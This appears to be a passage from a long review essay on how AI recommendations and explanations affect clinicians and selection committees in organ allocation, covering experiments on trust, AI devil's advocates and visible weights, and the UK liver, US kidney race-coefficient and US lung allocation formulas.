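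Doctors also responded to AI advice in a more realistic setting, a physical simulation of intensive care. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* reports that they changed their prescriptions in 46% of 228 trials after seeing an AI's suggestion. A system that recommends patients for transplant could have a similar influence even if nobody reads its explanations.

### Why trust can rise without better error detection

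*Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) found a moderate positive correlation across 90 studies between how explainable an AI system is and how much people trust it. More trust is useful only if people trust the right predictions. In one experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered 37.0% of questions correctly alone, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answers, and 48.8% after also seeing explanations, which nevertheless made them more confident. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that explanations written by a language model increased reliance on its predictions but not average accuracy. Fewer people were more accurate than the AI when the explanations were persuasive.

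An explanation of a wrong answer can consist of true statements. In Xu and colleagues' first experiment, the AI misclassified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma, and the written explanation was that the mole's two halves didn't match. A lay person could see in the photograph that this was roughly true and become more confident in the wrong diagnosis. To spot the mistake, they would have needed to know that harmless moles can also be asymmetric.

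The same thing could happen in a selection committee. If a system explains that patient A ranks first because A's condition is very urgent, the members can confirm the urgency from A's records. But they can't tell from this whether the system underestimated how much patient B would benefit.

People also have to find an explanation worth checking. Suppose a surgeon thinks an AI is wrong in 20% of cases and would spend 30 minutes to avoid one wrong decision. Working through a case from scratch takes 10 minutes and catches 90% of the errors. The expected benefit is 0.2 × 0.9 × 30 = 5.4 minutes, which is less than the 10 minutes it costs, so the surgeon accepts the advice unchecked. Now suppose that checking an explanation takes one minute and catches half of the errors. The benefit is 0.2 × 0.5 × 30 = 3 minutes, so checking is worthwhile. If it took five minutes, the surgeon would skip it and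 catch no more errors than before. (All these numbers are invented.)

An explanation is most likely to improve error detection when checking it takes much less effort than redoing the task. Some parts of an allocation score are this easy to check. A coordinator can compare the waiting time on the screen with the patient's record in seconds, and anyone can check the sum. If the screen showed only a final score, such as 0.64, the coordinator would have to reconstruct the whole calculation to find an error in either.

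Stating the weights doesn't make every part of a recommendation easier to check. A surgeon who wants to know whether B's expected benefit should be 0.9 still has to assess the graft and the patient much as before. A committee that sees urgency has a weight of 0.5 knows what to discuss, but deciding whether urgency deserves that weight is no quicker. Stated weights are thus better suited to catching factual and arithmetical errors than to catching bad predictions.

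Few experiments have tested visible weights on clinicians. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025) covers 31 evaluations, over 80% of which used post-hoc explanations, typically with small groups of clinicians. Such explanations may be inaccurate about what the model did, which would make even careful checking less useful.

### AI advice on kidney offers

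A project at Missouri University of Science and Technology comes much closer to allocation, because it is developing AI advice for the people who offer, accept and decline kidneys from deceased donors. The university's *Applying Technology Adoption Theory to Transplant* describes two deep-learning models the team has built. One uses up to 18 characteristics of a donated kidney to predict whether it will be transplanted. The other adds the recipient's characteristics to predict whether a surgeon will accept the kidney for that patient. Procurement organisations could use these predictions to identify hard-to-place kidneys early and offer them where surgeons are likely to accept.

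The models learn from surgeons' past decisions, because nobody can observe how well a declined kidney would have worked. A faithful explanation would therefore describe what surgeons usually do, which may differ from what they should do. If surgeons often decline usable kidneys from older donors, the model will correctly use the donor's age to predict refusal. A surgeon who sees age at the top of the explanation might take it as a medical reason to refuse, which would reinforce the habit that the project hopes to change.

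*Designing explainable AI to improve human-AI team performance* (Subramanian, Canfield and Shank, 2024) reports on interviews and workshops held with transplant professionals to find out what users want. Participants worked through mock kidney offers, including some where the AI's prediction was wrong. They also compared four displays. The first showed only a yes-or-no prediction. The second added a confidence rating, the third added a list of factors that raised or lowered the prediction, and the fourth added a rating of how sensitive the prediction was to each factor.

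In the workshops, surgeons wanted little or no explanation in easy cases, but almost everyone wanted the option of seeing one in hard cases. Staff at procurement organisations mainly wanted early warning of hard-to-place kidneys, while those at transplant centres mostly saw the AI as a second opinion. These preferences do not show which display would lead professionals to better decisions. Subramanian and colleagues also reviewed 87 papers and found that explanations improve trust but do not always make people and AI perform better together.

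The team planned to measure effects on behaviour with SimUNet, UNOS's simulator for kidney offers. Earlier SimUNet studies included only transplant surgeons, so UNOS began adapting it for procurement staff, with field experiments due to start in September 2025. The team also planned a randomised trial in a realistic simulation to estimate how many more kidneys would be used. More transplants would be important for patients but would not show that staff had reasoned better about the offers.

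Transplant staff have little time for repeated experiments, so the researchers also test explanations on people making decisions about houses. Like decisions about kidney offers, these involve weighing many characteristics, and experts can reasonably disagree about them. Housing decisions are useful for testing how people read a display, but less useful for studying fairness, because house buyers don't have to justify their choice to a patient who doesn't get a kidney.

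*Integrating Surgeon Expertise and AI* describes another of the project's models, which would advise surgeons using their own rules. The developers interview each surgeon about how they assess kidneys and combine the answers with the deep-learning models' predictions. Unlike Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg's proposed model, this one relies on surgeons' accounts of their judgements, and these may be as inaccurate as the Plymouth GPs' accounts were. But the model could also help find such mistakes. If a surgeon says the cause of the donor's death matters but regularly departs from the model's advice when it takes this into account, the surgeon would know to reconsider that factor.

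### What clinicians ask for

Clinicians say they want explanations, even though experiments show little effect on accuracy. Yüksel Elgin and Elgin (2024) interviewed 23 doctors, nurses, administrators and ethicists in Turkey for *Ethical implications of AI-driven clinical decision support systems on healthcare resource allocation*. A neurologist who might rely on AI for allocation said, "I need to be able to understand and explain its reasoning to my patients". Participants accepted less detail for scheduling and stock control, but wanted to understand the reasoning behind major trade-offs between patients. Some already compared AI recommendations with other data, or recorded why they had overridden them.

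These were people's own accounts of what they wanted and did, and the study did not require experience of AI in allocation specifically. Other studies disagree on how well such opinions predict the effects of explanations. In Spitzer and colleagues' study, the groups differed in accuracy but found the advice about equally helpful. In Nicolson and colleagues' small study, the clinicians who found explanations helpful were the ones whose estimates tended to improve.

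Clinicians may also want explanations for reasons unrelated to accuracy. The neurologist wanted to be able to answer patients' questions, and an explanation could help with that even if it never changed a decision. But the explanation would have to be faithful, or the doctor would give patients a false account.

In *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (Clark, Wragg and colleagues, 2024), seven intensive-care nurses and junior doctors described how they decide when a patient can leave the unit. They look at test results and trends, watch from the end of the bed how the patient looks and behaves, and consider whether a suitable ward has a free bed and enough staff. Colleagues sometimes point out a drug or a blood test that they had missed. The group thought AI explanations could likewise draw attention to missed information or prompt new ideas,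 but could also bias their judgement. Even a complete explanation of a model's reasoning may leave out what a nurse noticed at the bedside, because it can't include information the system never recorded.

### Accuracy and the quality of reasoning

Few of these experiments measured how well clinicians reasoned. A selection committee might consider a case more carefully because of an explanation and still choose the same patient. An experiment that recorded only final decisions would miss this improvement. The small average effect that Haag found is therefore evidence against the claim that explanations make people more accurate, but it is only indirect evidence about whether explanations improve deliberation.

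Xu and colleagues came somewhat closer to measuring deliberation by asking doctors how confident they were. The correlation between the doctors' confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. This is a real benefit, because doctors who can tell which of their answers are doubtful know when to ask a colleague. Accuracy figures alone would not show this benefit, but the correlation doesn't show how the doctors reached their answers.

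Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that they know little about how the doctors in their study made decisions, and suggest asking clinicians to think aloud. For allocation, researchers could have committee members write down their reasons before and after seeing a system's weights. Independent raters who didn't know which reasons came first could judge which set dealt more fully with both patients' claims. A comparison group would reconsider each case without seeing the weights.

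## Ways of presenting AI advice to a committee

Members of a selection committee argue with each other, but they also defer to senior colleagues and sometimes settle on the first acceptable answer so that they can move on to the next patient. Discussion could expose a mistake that a clinician reading the AI advice alone would have missed, or it could lead several members to support a wrong recommendation. No published trial appears to have tested AI advice with a real selection committee. Most of the evidence comes from volunteers who met for an hour or two and from one large trial with child protection teams.

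### The recommendation first

In the simplest design, everyone sees the AI's recommendation and then discusses the case. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* with US online workers, who predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Participants saw eight facts about each defendant and a prediction from COMPAS, a commercial tool that several US states have used. The experiment had 93 people decide alone and 92 groups of two or three discuss each case in a chatroom until they agreed.

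| | Individuals | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 55.3% | 57.8% |
| Agreed with the AI | 60% | 73% |
| Agreed when the AI was right | 63% | 76% |
| Agreed when the AI was wrong | 53% | 68% |

The difference in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Groups agreed with the AI more often than individuals did, by 13 percentage points when it was right and 15 when it was wrong, so discussion did not help them tell good advice from bad.

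Part of the increase may come from pooling opinions. If three people each have an independent 60% chance of agreeing with the AI, the majority will agree with it about 65% of the time. The experiment also had no groups without AI, so nobody knows how often groups would have reached the same answers unaided. But the AI did influence some groups. In the chat logs, some opened with its prediction, and others used it to break a deadlock: "since we can't agree, let's just go with the machine". A committee that settled a deadlock over patients A and B this way would stop talking just when its members had found a disagreement worth examining.

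Discussion had one clear benefit, which was to narrow the racial gap in accuracy. Individuals were 14 points less accurate about Black defendants than about white ones, but for groups the gap was only 1.8 points. Neither individuals nor groups learned much about how COMPAS worked, though. After more than a dozen cases, their ratings of how much each fact mattered to it had almost no correlation with the truth (0.05 for individuals and 0.10 for groups), so people evidently don't learn a system's weights just by watching its recommendations.

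*Humans in the Group, Computers in the Coop* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2026) found that groups relied on AI less than individuals did. In the study, 46 Master's students solved logic puzzles, 22 of them alone and the rest in six groups of four. A simulated chatbot gave 13 right answers and 6 wrong ones. Discussion with other students improved performance more than the chatbot did.

The type of task may explain the conflict. Someone who solves a puzzle can show the others why the answer is right, but nobody can show that a defendant will reoffend. Allocation involves both kinds of question, so committees might resist bad advice about facts but still accept it about values. Six groups of students are weak evidence for this.

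### A risk score in real meetings

The closest thing to a trial with an allocation committee took place in a large Colorado county, where teams of about five social workers meet each weekday to decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. They investigate about 30% of reports. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomly selected families for whom the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted each child's risk of removal to foster care. The trial lasted 17 months and covered 4,681 children. Teams heard the allegation first, then looked up the score, and discussed the case until they all agreed.

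Children whose teams had access to the score later had fewer hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. An index of six such kinds was 0.05 standard deviations lower (p = 0.046). Injury admissions were 21% lower, although that result alone falls just short of statistical significance. The teams did not investigate more families, or more of the children with high scores. They seem to have become better at choosing which children to visit by combining the score with what they knew about the current allegation.

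The teams' meeting notes also changed. Mentions of siblings or custody rose by 4.1 percentage points, and words about timing, such as "new" or "prior", rose by 4.3 points. Meetings did not get noticeably longer. Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved the teams some work in piecing together a family's history, so they could focus more on what had changed. Word counts are a crude measure of reasoning, but this is rare evidence that AI can alter what professionals discuss when the outcome matters.

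The tool gave no recommendation and did not explain individual scores, so these teams improved without seeing how it weighted its inputs. They did know what information the score used and that it excluded the new allegation. For a committee, knowing what a system leaves out may be as useful as knowing how it weights what it includes. The score was also purely a prediction, so the trial cannot show how teams would respond to a system whose output included a judgment about how to weigh urgency against benefit.

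### Arguing against the advice

Committees can assign someone to be devil's advocate and argue against the favoured option, but people often play this role half-heartedly, and it can make them unpopular. *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, an early chatbot model, in the role. The study had 350 people in 120 groups, who were again predicting reoffending. Members first made their own predictions, then saw an AI's prediction, discussed the case and voted. The devil's advocate opposed either the AI or the group's initial majority. It either asked three questions at the start of the discussion or kept replying throughout, challenging anyone who defended the position it opposed.

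Only the version of the advocate that kept arguing against the AI significantly improved accuracy over groups without an advocate, by 0.135 standard deviations (p = 0.047). Because each decision is either right or wrong, this is at most about 7 percentage points. Four versions were tested, so one result this close to the significance threshold could well be chance. No version significantly reduced agreement with wrong predictions. The researchers had deliberately trained the AI without Black defendants who had few previous offences, and the advocate did not reliably help groups with those cases. A selection committee would face the same problem if its system's training data lacked some kind of patient.

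The arguing had social drawbacks. Groups with this advocate wrote about 200 more words than those without one, and rated the usefulness of their teammates' information at 3.8 out of 5, compared with 4.4. They also rated their own performance lower than groups in any other condition did, although they performed best.

A social worker on a transplant committee may have to contradict the head surgeon. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" who held the minority view. When an AI posted its own counterarguments, the atmosphere became more flexible and satisfaction rose. In another condition, juniors could also privately send objections to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. Juniors then contributed more but felt less safe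 and less satisfied, perhaps because they were uncomfortable watching colleagues dismiss their views as a machine's.

Similar experiments suggest modest benefits. In *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025), a junior member said the AI advocate made them feel less alone in disagreeing, but another doubted it was worth the effort if the outcome stayed the same. In *Robot can reduce superior's dominance in group discussions with human social hierarchy* (2025), groups of three discussed topics including how AI should take part in organ allocation.

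An AI advocate in an allocation meeting could easily bring in its own values. The instructions in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) could limit this. They tell a language model to identify the group's favourite candidate and argue for a rival using only the facts, without claiming that any attribute matters more than another. If the committee favoured patient B, the model could point out how ill patient A is and leave the members to decide how much that should count.

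### Own judgement first

Cognitive forcing means designing a decision aid so that people have to think before they can rely on it, for instance by making them commit to an answer before they see the advice. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that cognitive forcing reduced over-reliance, according to Chiang and colleagues' 2024 paper. A committee member who has already written down an answer can compare it with the system's. If everyone writes an answer before anyone speaks, junior members also have to form a view before they hear the surgeon's.

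It is less clear that forming a judgment before seeing the AI's advice helps groups. Members of every group in the devil's advocate experiment first made private predictions, so the experiment can't show what difference those predictions made. Natali and colleagues had some groups talk before seeing the AI's answer and others afterwards, but they had only six groups in total. The experiments on moral advice also found that people often abandon a decision they have already made when advice opposes it.

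A much larger experiment suggests that the kind of preparation matters. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind and MIT randomised 1,173 people in 391 groups of three. Before the discussion, some participants worked through their views with a chatbot that did not steer them towards any position. Others reflected without help or did not reflect at all. The researchers scored the discussions on the Discourse Quality Index, an established measure of how well people justify their positions and how they treat opposing ones.

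Discussions after the chatbot sessions scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those with no prior reflection and 0.27 higher than those after unaided reflection. Unaided reflection therefore seems to have improved scores very little. The chatbot helped most in groups whose members disagreed, and its users reported understanding opposing arguments better.

This is the strongest experimental evidence that AI can improve deliberation itself, as distinct from accuracy or agreement. But the chatbot improved deliberation by helping people examine their views, without showing them a recommendation or weights.

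The extra discussion takes time. In *Knowledge-Certainty Diversity Predicts Human-Human and Human-AI Open-Ended Discussion Synergy* (2025), 60 people answered 42 questions on internal medicine. Some then discussed the questions in groups of three, which took a median of 51 minutes, while others answered them again alone in 11 minutes. For three people, that is about two and a half hours of total working time instead of half an hour. A committee deciding who joins a waiting list often has time for this, but a transplant team with one hour to accept a kidney probably doesn't.

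### Evidence without a recommendation

In 2023, the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed that decision aids present the evidence for and against each option instead of recommending one. For patient A, the screen would show great urgency as evidence for, and a modest expected benefit and a shorter wait as evidence against. Without a recommendation, the members would have to weigh the evidence and break ties themselves. Miller argued for this design but did not test it. The nearest tested example is the Colorado score, which gave teams information without recommending a decision.

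This design is hard to combine with stated weights. If the screen shows the weights next to both patients' values, anyone can work out that patient B scores higher, which amounts to a recommendation. To get the benefits of both, a committee could discuss the patients' values first and see the weights afterwards.

Another possibility is to let people discuss their reasons with the AI. *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (2024) describes a system in which a person and an AI each give a view of a university applicant and then discuss the features on which they differ. Participants relied on the AI more appropriately and performed better than people who saw ordinary explanations. However, some of the improvement may have come from facts that the AI could supply in conversation but the ordinary display lacked, such as how an applicant's scores compared with everyone else's. Participants also worked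 without colleagues, and none belonged to the actual admissions committee.

*AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025) explores an AI that builds on the user's reasoning. This probably makes the AI easier to use, because the user never has to make sense of a separate AI viewpoint. But Demaree-Cotton and colleagues' argument depends on a committee learning from the difference between its weights and the system's, which it can't do if the system has no weights of its own.

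### Weights that members can inspect and change

*Deliberating with AI* (Zhang, Walker and colleagues, 2023) came closest to testing that argument with people who knew the decisions first-hand. Seven faculty members and nine students at a US university examined how their master's programme had chosen among 2,207 past applicants. They met in four online sessions of two to two and a half hours, with separate sessions for faculty and students. Each session used a weighted sum of up to 18 features, fitted to past admissions decisions.

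Participants chose which features they thought should count, first alone and then as a group. The tool fitted a model to each choice and displayed the weights side by side. It also let them look up past applicants for whom the model's decision would have differed from the real committee's.

The weights prompted the kind of discussion that the argument predicts. One faculty member noticed how heavily past committees had relied on the GRE, a standardised test that the programme no longer used. Another found applicants admitted with high maths scores and low scores elsewhere, and concluded, "Looks like we overvalued the GRE Quant". Students wondered whether GRE scores had compensated for attending a less prestigious university.

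These insights may be wrong because the data contained no essays or recommendation letters, either of which could have been the real reason for admitting someone with uneven scores. The individual models also didn't show each participant's own weights, since participants picked only the features and past decisions determined the weights. Faculty members mostly avoided discussing gender and ethnicity, although both were on the screen.

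Zhang and colleagues had no comparison group and did not measure whether later admissions decisions improved. Their study shows that people can use visible weights to question an institution's habits, but it does not show how often they do so or whether they are right to.

Several participants wanted to change the weights themselves. One student asked for a sliding scale for each feature, and a faculty member wanted the weight of one feature to depend on the value of another. With sliders, a committee could see how much the weights would have to change to reverse a ranking. None of the experiments reviewed here measured whether sliders improve decisions, and sliders would make it even easier to pick weights that justify a choice already made. Fixing the weights before anyone sees the patients would make that harder to do.

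### An invented committee meeting

Suppose a surgeon, a physician, a social worker and a nurse have to rank patients A and B. They have already agreed on the scales, including how many years of waiting count as 1. Before learning who the patients are, each privately records three weights. The coordinator then reveals everyone's weights at the same time, followed by the system's.

| | Urgency | Benefit | Waiting time | Score for A | Score for B |
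|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Physician | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Social worker | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Nurse | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Members' average | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| System | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.64 |

**Recording weights first.** Some indirect evidence supports this step. Cognitive forcing has reduced over-reliance, but that finding is about people's answers, not their weights. The Plymouth GPs were mistaken about their own weights, which is a reason to distrust the numbers in the table, so each member also writes down which patient they would put first. The physician has written A, although his weights favour B. He realises he was thinking of A's young children, who are not counted in the formula.

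**Seeing the system's weights.** Three of the four members have weights that favour B, as the system's do, so an ordinary meeting might end here. The table shows that the surgeon prefers B because of the expected benefit, and the social worker mostly because of B's longer wait. They would disagree about a patient who had waited for years but had little to gain. The members' average weights would have hidden this difference, because each is within 0.05 of the system's. The evidence for showing weights comes only from discussions. Zhang and colleagues' sessions suggest that such a display can get people talking about their criteria.

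**Explaining the largest gap (no direct evidence).** The surgeon gives benefit a weight of 0.6 and the system gives it 0.3, so she has to explain the difference. She says that a graft that fails early uses up an organ and sends the patient back to the list. The nurse asks whether someone who may die within weeks should wait behind a patient who would gain more years. The surgeon then admits that she also distrusts A's urgency score, which relies on a month-old blood test. This doubt is about a prediction, so a new test can settle it. She moves 0.1 from benefit to urgency, but B still leads by 0.71 to 0.59. The reflection experiment gives some reason to expect that questions like the nurse's improve a discussion, but nobody seems to have tested a rule requiring members to explain a gap in weights.

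Before the vote, a language model or a colleague can use the facts to make the best case for the patient the AI did not recommend. The evidence for this step is weak. It consists of a small accuracy gain from one of four devil's advocates tested, on a different kind of task.

The committee ranks B first unless the new blood test changes the ranking. Under the system's weights, A would rank first if the test raised A's urgency from 0.9 to above 0.92. The coordinator records the surgeon's revised weights and her reason for them. At the next meeting, the committee can check whether her rankings fit those weights or still fit the old ones. There is no evidence yet for checking the next case in this way.

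## What happened when allocation formulas published their weights

A selection committee has perhaps an hour to study a system's weights and only a few patients to try them on. Doctors, statisticians and patients have had years to examine the weights in national allocation formulas, with thousands of real outcomes to compare them against. Formulas for livers in the UK and for kidneys and lungs in the US each put a group of patients at a disadvantage, but the problem was plain from the weights only in the kidney case.

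### How the UK liver score measures benefit

In March 2018, NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the UK's transplant system, began using the Transplant Benefit Score to offer livers from donors who were brain-stem dead. The score uses seven facts about the donor and 21 about the recipient (Attia, Rowe and colleagues, 2023, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*). It predicts how long each patient would survive with the donated liver and how long without a transplant. The patient with the largest difference gets the first offer.

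The British Liver Trust, a charity, describes ranking by benefit as a mix of ranking by need, which puts the sickest first, and ranking by utility, which favours whoever is likely to live longest with the new liver. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) explains that a working group set up in 2013 looked for the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. The group recommended ranking by benefit in November 2014.

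The predictions come from survival models of this form:

S(t) = S₀(t)^exp(Σᵢ βᵢxᵢ)

S₀(t) is the chance that a reference patient is still alive at time t, each xᵢ is a difference between the actual patient and the reference patient, and βᵢ is the weight on that difference. One of the original reference patients was a 51-year-old man with alcohol-related liver disease. The computer adds up each survival curve over five years to get the expected days alive, at most about 1,826. The score is the expected days with the transplant minus the expected days without it.

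The weights are only part of this calculation. Suppose a patient's test results double the risk of death. If the reference patient has an 80% chance of surviving a year, this patient's chance is 0.8², or 64%. If the reference patient's chance is 90%, the same weights give 81%. (These numbers are invented.)

The choice of reference patient had a large effect on which patients came first for a liver. *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a November 2021 paper from NHS Blood and Transplant, reports tests of 14 versions of the formula. Two versions used the same updated records and differed only in the reference patient's registration year. Liver cancer patients came first for 3% of livers under one and 21% under the other.

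### Why younger patients scored low

In 2024, Attia and several of the same colleagues published an analysis of age. They combined the records of 1,808 people assessed at the Scottish transplant unit who were ill enough for the waiting list with synthetic data, and calculated their benefit scores. Patients under 50 and patients over 60 had the same median score, 56, on the standard UK measure of liver disease severity, but their benefit scores were very different.

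| Median | Aged 25–49 | Aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted days alive without a transplant | 861 | 263 |
| Predicted days alive with a transplant | 1,573 | 1,599 |
| Transplant Benefit Score | 706 | 1,317 |

Some older patients could score high enough to expect an offer while still too well to meet the minimum criteria for a transplant. Many younger patients had to become dangerously ill before they scored that high. The US and Eurotransplant (continental European) systems that the researchers used for comparison did not prioritise by age.

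The five-year limit explains much of this. Suppose the younger patient in the table would live for 30 years with a new liver and the older one for 15. The transplant would add about 28 years to the younger patient's life and about 14 to the older one's. But the formula stops counting after five years, so both get credit for a little over four years of survival with the transplant, and the older patient scores higher because they would die sooner without it.

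Arvind Narayanan, Wang and colleagues also point out in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that predicted survival after a transplant hardly affects the ranking, because about 85% of recipients survive for five years and the prediction is nearly the same for most groups. A score designed to measure benefit therefore mostly measures need. A reader of the weights on survival after a transplant could easily assume that they mattered more than they did.

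The predictions may also be wrong. The formula predicts that, without a transplant, older patients will survive less than a third as long as equally ill younger patients. Older people do tend to die sooner, but the 2021 paper acknowledged that most patients leave the list within two years, which leaves few deaths from which to estimate longer survival. Better data could correct such an error. The five-year limit is harder to classify, because the developers chose it when longer follow-up was not readily available, but it also gives no value to survival beyond five years.

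The scheme had a reasonable defence. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024) reports that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years without harming survival after transplant. Someone likely to die within nine months also has a strong claim to a liver at any age. Later results are less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports that the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list ranged from 6% to 12% after the change, compared with 10% to 11% before it.

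### Who found the faults in the liver score

In 2015, three years before the scheme began, a patient group warned the official consultation that the five-year limit would underestimate the benefit to younger patients. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues quote the group's submission. The group could identify the problem from what the formula was going to predict, so it didn't need the weights or any outcomes.

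The people with the power to recommend changes were deliberating throughout. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Terms of Reference for Organ Specific Advisory Groups* require the Liver Advisory Group to meet at least twice a year. They give one vote to each liver transplant centre and one to a representative of child patients, but none to adult patients.

This group received evidence about age in the November 2021 paper. The statisticians had run each version of the formula on 559 donors and 1,194 patient registrations. Under the version they recommended, people aged 17 to 49 would have received 24% of the livers, compared with 28% of the actual transplants. This age group made up 31% of the list. The paper attributed the drop to giving more livers to cancer patients, who tend to be older.

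The same paper shows that its working group was willing to trade survival for fairness. One version would have produced an estimated 4,131 patient-years, compared with 3,886 for the version the group recommended. The group rejected the first because cancer patients, 21% of the list, ranked first for only 3% of livers. That value judgement was defensible, but the group made no similar adjustment for younger patients.

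Over roughly the first three years, cancer patients were 58% more likely than other patients to leave the list because they had died or deteriorated. To find out why, Attia and colleagues added cancer to the records of simulated patients with liver disease. The formula then predicted that these patients would live longer without a transplant, about twice as long if the tumour was small, and their chance of an offer fell.

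The absurd result came from the formula's use of separate models for patients with and without cancer, each fitted to different people, and not from any single weight. It appeared only when someone ran the same patient through both models. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues contrast this with a well-known model that rated pneumonia patients as safer if they had asthma. Patients with asthma did fare better, but only because hospitals sent them to intensive care. Researchers caught the problem before anyone used the model, and the case is now a standard argument for models with readable coefficients.

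In November 2023, the Financial Times reported that Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old liver patient with cystic fibrosis, had learned by accident that the score existed. When she asked the health service how it worked, staff repeatedly told her she wouldn't understand. She eventually found a web calculator built by the surgeon and data scientist Ewen Harrison, one of Attia's co-authors, and his team. It let her see how her age affected her score without having to follow the mathematics. But she had no way to appeal, and her doctors could not override the result.

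### What the UK has changed

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the formula in October 2022, mainly to help cancer patients. In May 2023, after a discussion in its monitoring committee, it set the weight for being a hospital inpatient to zero. Neither change removed the five-year limit.

In April 2025, seven patient organisations submitted a joint response to a formal review of the scheme. In PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025), they asked the service to reconsider the weighting of age and to count more of the years a patient might gain. They also complained that the weight given to each variable was "not clear". By then the score had been in use for seven years, and anyone could try it online.

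PSC Support is a charity for people with a bile duct disease often diagnosed in young adults. In its *NLOS* statement of September 2025, a reply to the draft recommendations, the charity backed proposals to stop using age as an unadjusted variable, move to a need-based score that includes quality of life, give people a tool to calculate their priority, and introduce appeals. It was also alarmed that earlier changes to the scheme, which the responsible groups had agreed to, had gone unimplemented for more than five years.

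Local doctors could partly compensate for the score, because livers from donors whose hearts have stopped go to a nearby transplant centre, which chooses the recipient itself. PSC Support calls this a lifeline for some of its patients and wants it to continue until the new scheme has proved fair.

The review was complete by the end of 2025. Manas (2025), in *Medical Director Bulletin*, announced that Ian Rowe, who co-authored both critical studies, and Lisa Mumford would lead the review's implementation. The bulletin also reported that the service had recruited patient partners for its organ advisory groups, which now need them for a quorum. Ten years after the patient group's warning, the allocation policy that took effect in October 2025 still ranked most adults by benefit.

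### The race coefficient in kidney function

The US kidney case involved a published multiplier for race. Doctors usually estimate kidney function from age, sex and the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. A widely used formula from 1999 multiplied the result by about 1.2 if the patient was Black, and its 2009 successor multiplied it by 1.159. In the study behind the first formula, Black participants had better measured kidney function, on average, than other participants with the same creatinine level. The researchers suggested differences in muscle mass as a reason.

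The race coefficient was used to predict kidney function, but under a transplant rule it could also delay when Black patients began building up waiting time. Adults in the US can start to build up this time, the main factor in their kidney ranking, once their estimated function falls to 20 or they begin dialysis. Suppose two patients of the same age and sex have the same creatinine level, and the formula gives 18 before any adjustment for race. The white patient qualifies, but the Black patient does not because his result becomes 18 × 1.159 = 20.9.

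With the race coefficient of 1.159, a Black patient would qualify only when his unadjusted kidney function estimate fell to 20 / 1.159, or about 17.3. He would lose 11 months of waiting time if his kidney function declined by 3 points a year, and almost two years if it declined by 1.5. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021) analyzed the records of 1,658 Black patients with chronic kidney disease and estimated that the median time to reach the threshold was 1.9 years shorter without the coefficient.

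People found the fault in the race coefficient by reading the formula. Many laboratories printed two results on the same report, one for Black patients and one for everyone else. Doctors and medical students objected that race is a social category and a poor stand-in for muscle mass, and some hospitals dropped the coefficient from 2017 onwards. Vyas, Eisenstein and Jones discussed it alongside similar adjustments in other fields of medicine in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2020). By then, the coefficient had been public for two decades. Publishing it had not protected patients, probably because it came with a plausible-sounding medical explanation and few people had worked out how it affected waiting times.

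The official deliberation came after the criticism. In 2020, the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology formed a task force. In September 2021, it recommended a new formula that did not include race. The national transplant network required hospitals to use race-neutral formulas from July 2022. From January 2023, it also required them to identify Black patients whose listing the old calculation had delayed and apply to restore the waiting time those patients had lost.

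By mid-March 2024, more than 14,300 Black candidates had gained an average of two years of waiting time, and more than 2,800 of them had received a transplant, the Associated Press reported. One recipient was Jazmin Evans, whose hospital had told her that she should have joined the list in 2015 instead of 2019.

The formula still made errors after the coefficient was removed. Inker, Eneanya and colleagues (2021) compared the old and new formulas with direct measurements of kidney function. The 2009 formula overestimated function by a median of 3.7 points in Black participants and 0.5 in others. The new formula underestimated it by 3.6 points in Black participants and overestimated it by 3.9 in others. The errors are now similar in size but opposite in direction, which favours Black transplant candidates. Someone still had to decide which pattern of errors was acceptable, and could not do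 so from the data alone.

### The US lung score

In March 2023, the US transplant network began ranking lung candidates with a composite allocation score, and it planned to extend the general design to other organs. *Designing Continuous Distribution for Liver Allocation* (2022) describes that design as a weighted sum of medical priority, patient biology, access and the efficiency of placing the organ. For lungs, the maximum points add up to 100.

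| Consideration | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Expected survival without a transplant | 25 |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25 |
| Being under 18 | 20 |
| Having been a living organ donor | 5 |
| Blood type | 5 |
| Height | 5 |
| Immune sensitivity to donor organs | 5 |
| Ease of transporting the lungs | 10 |

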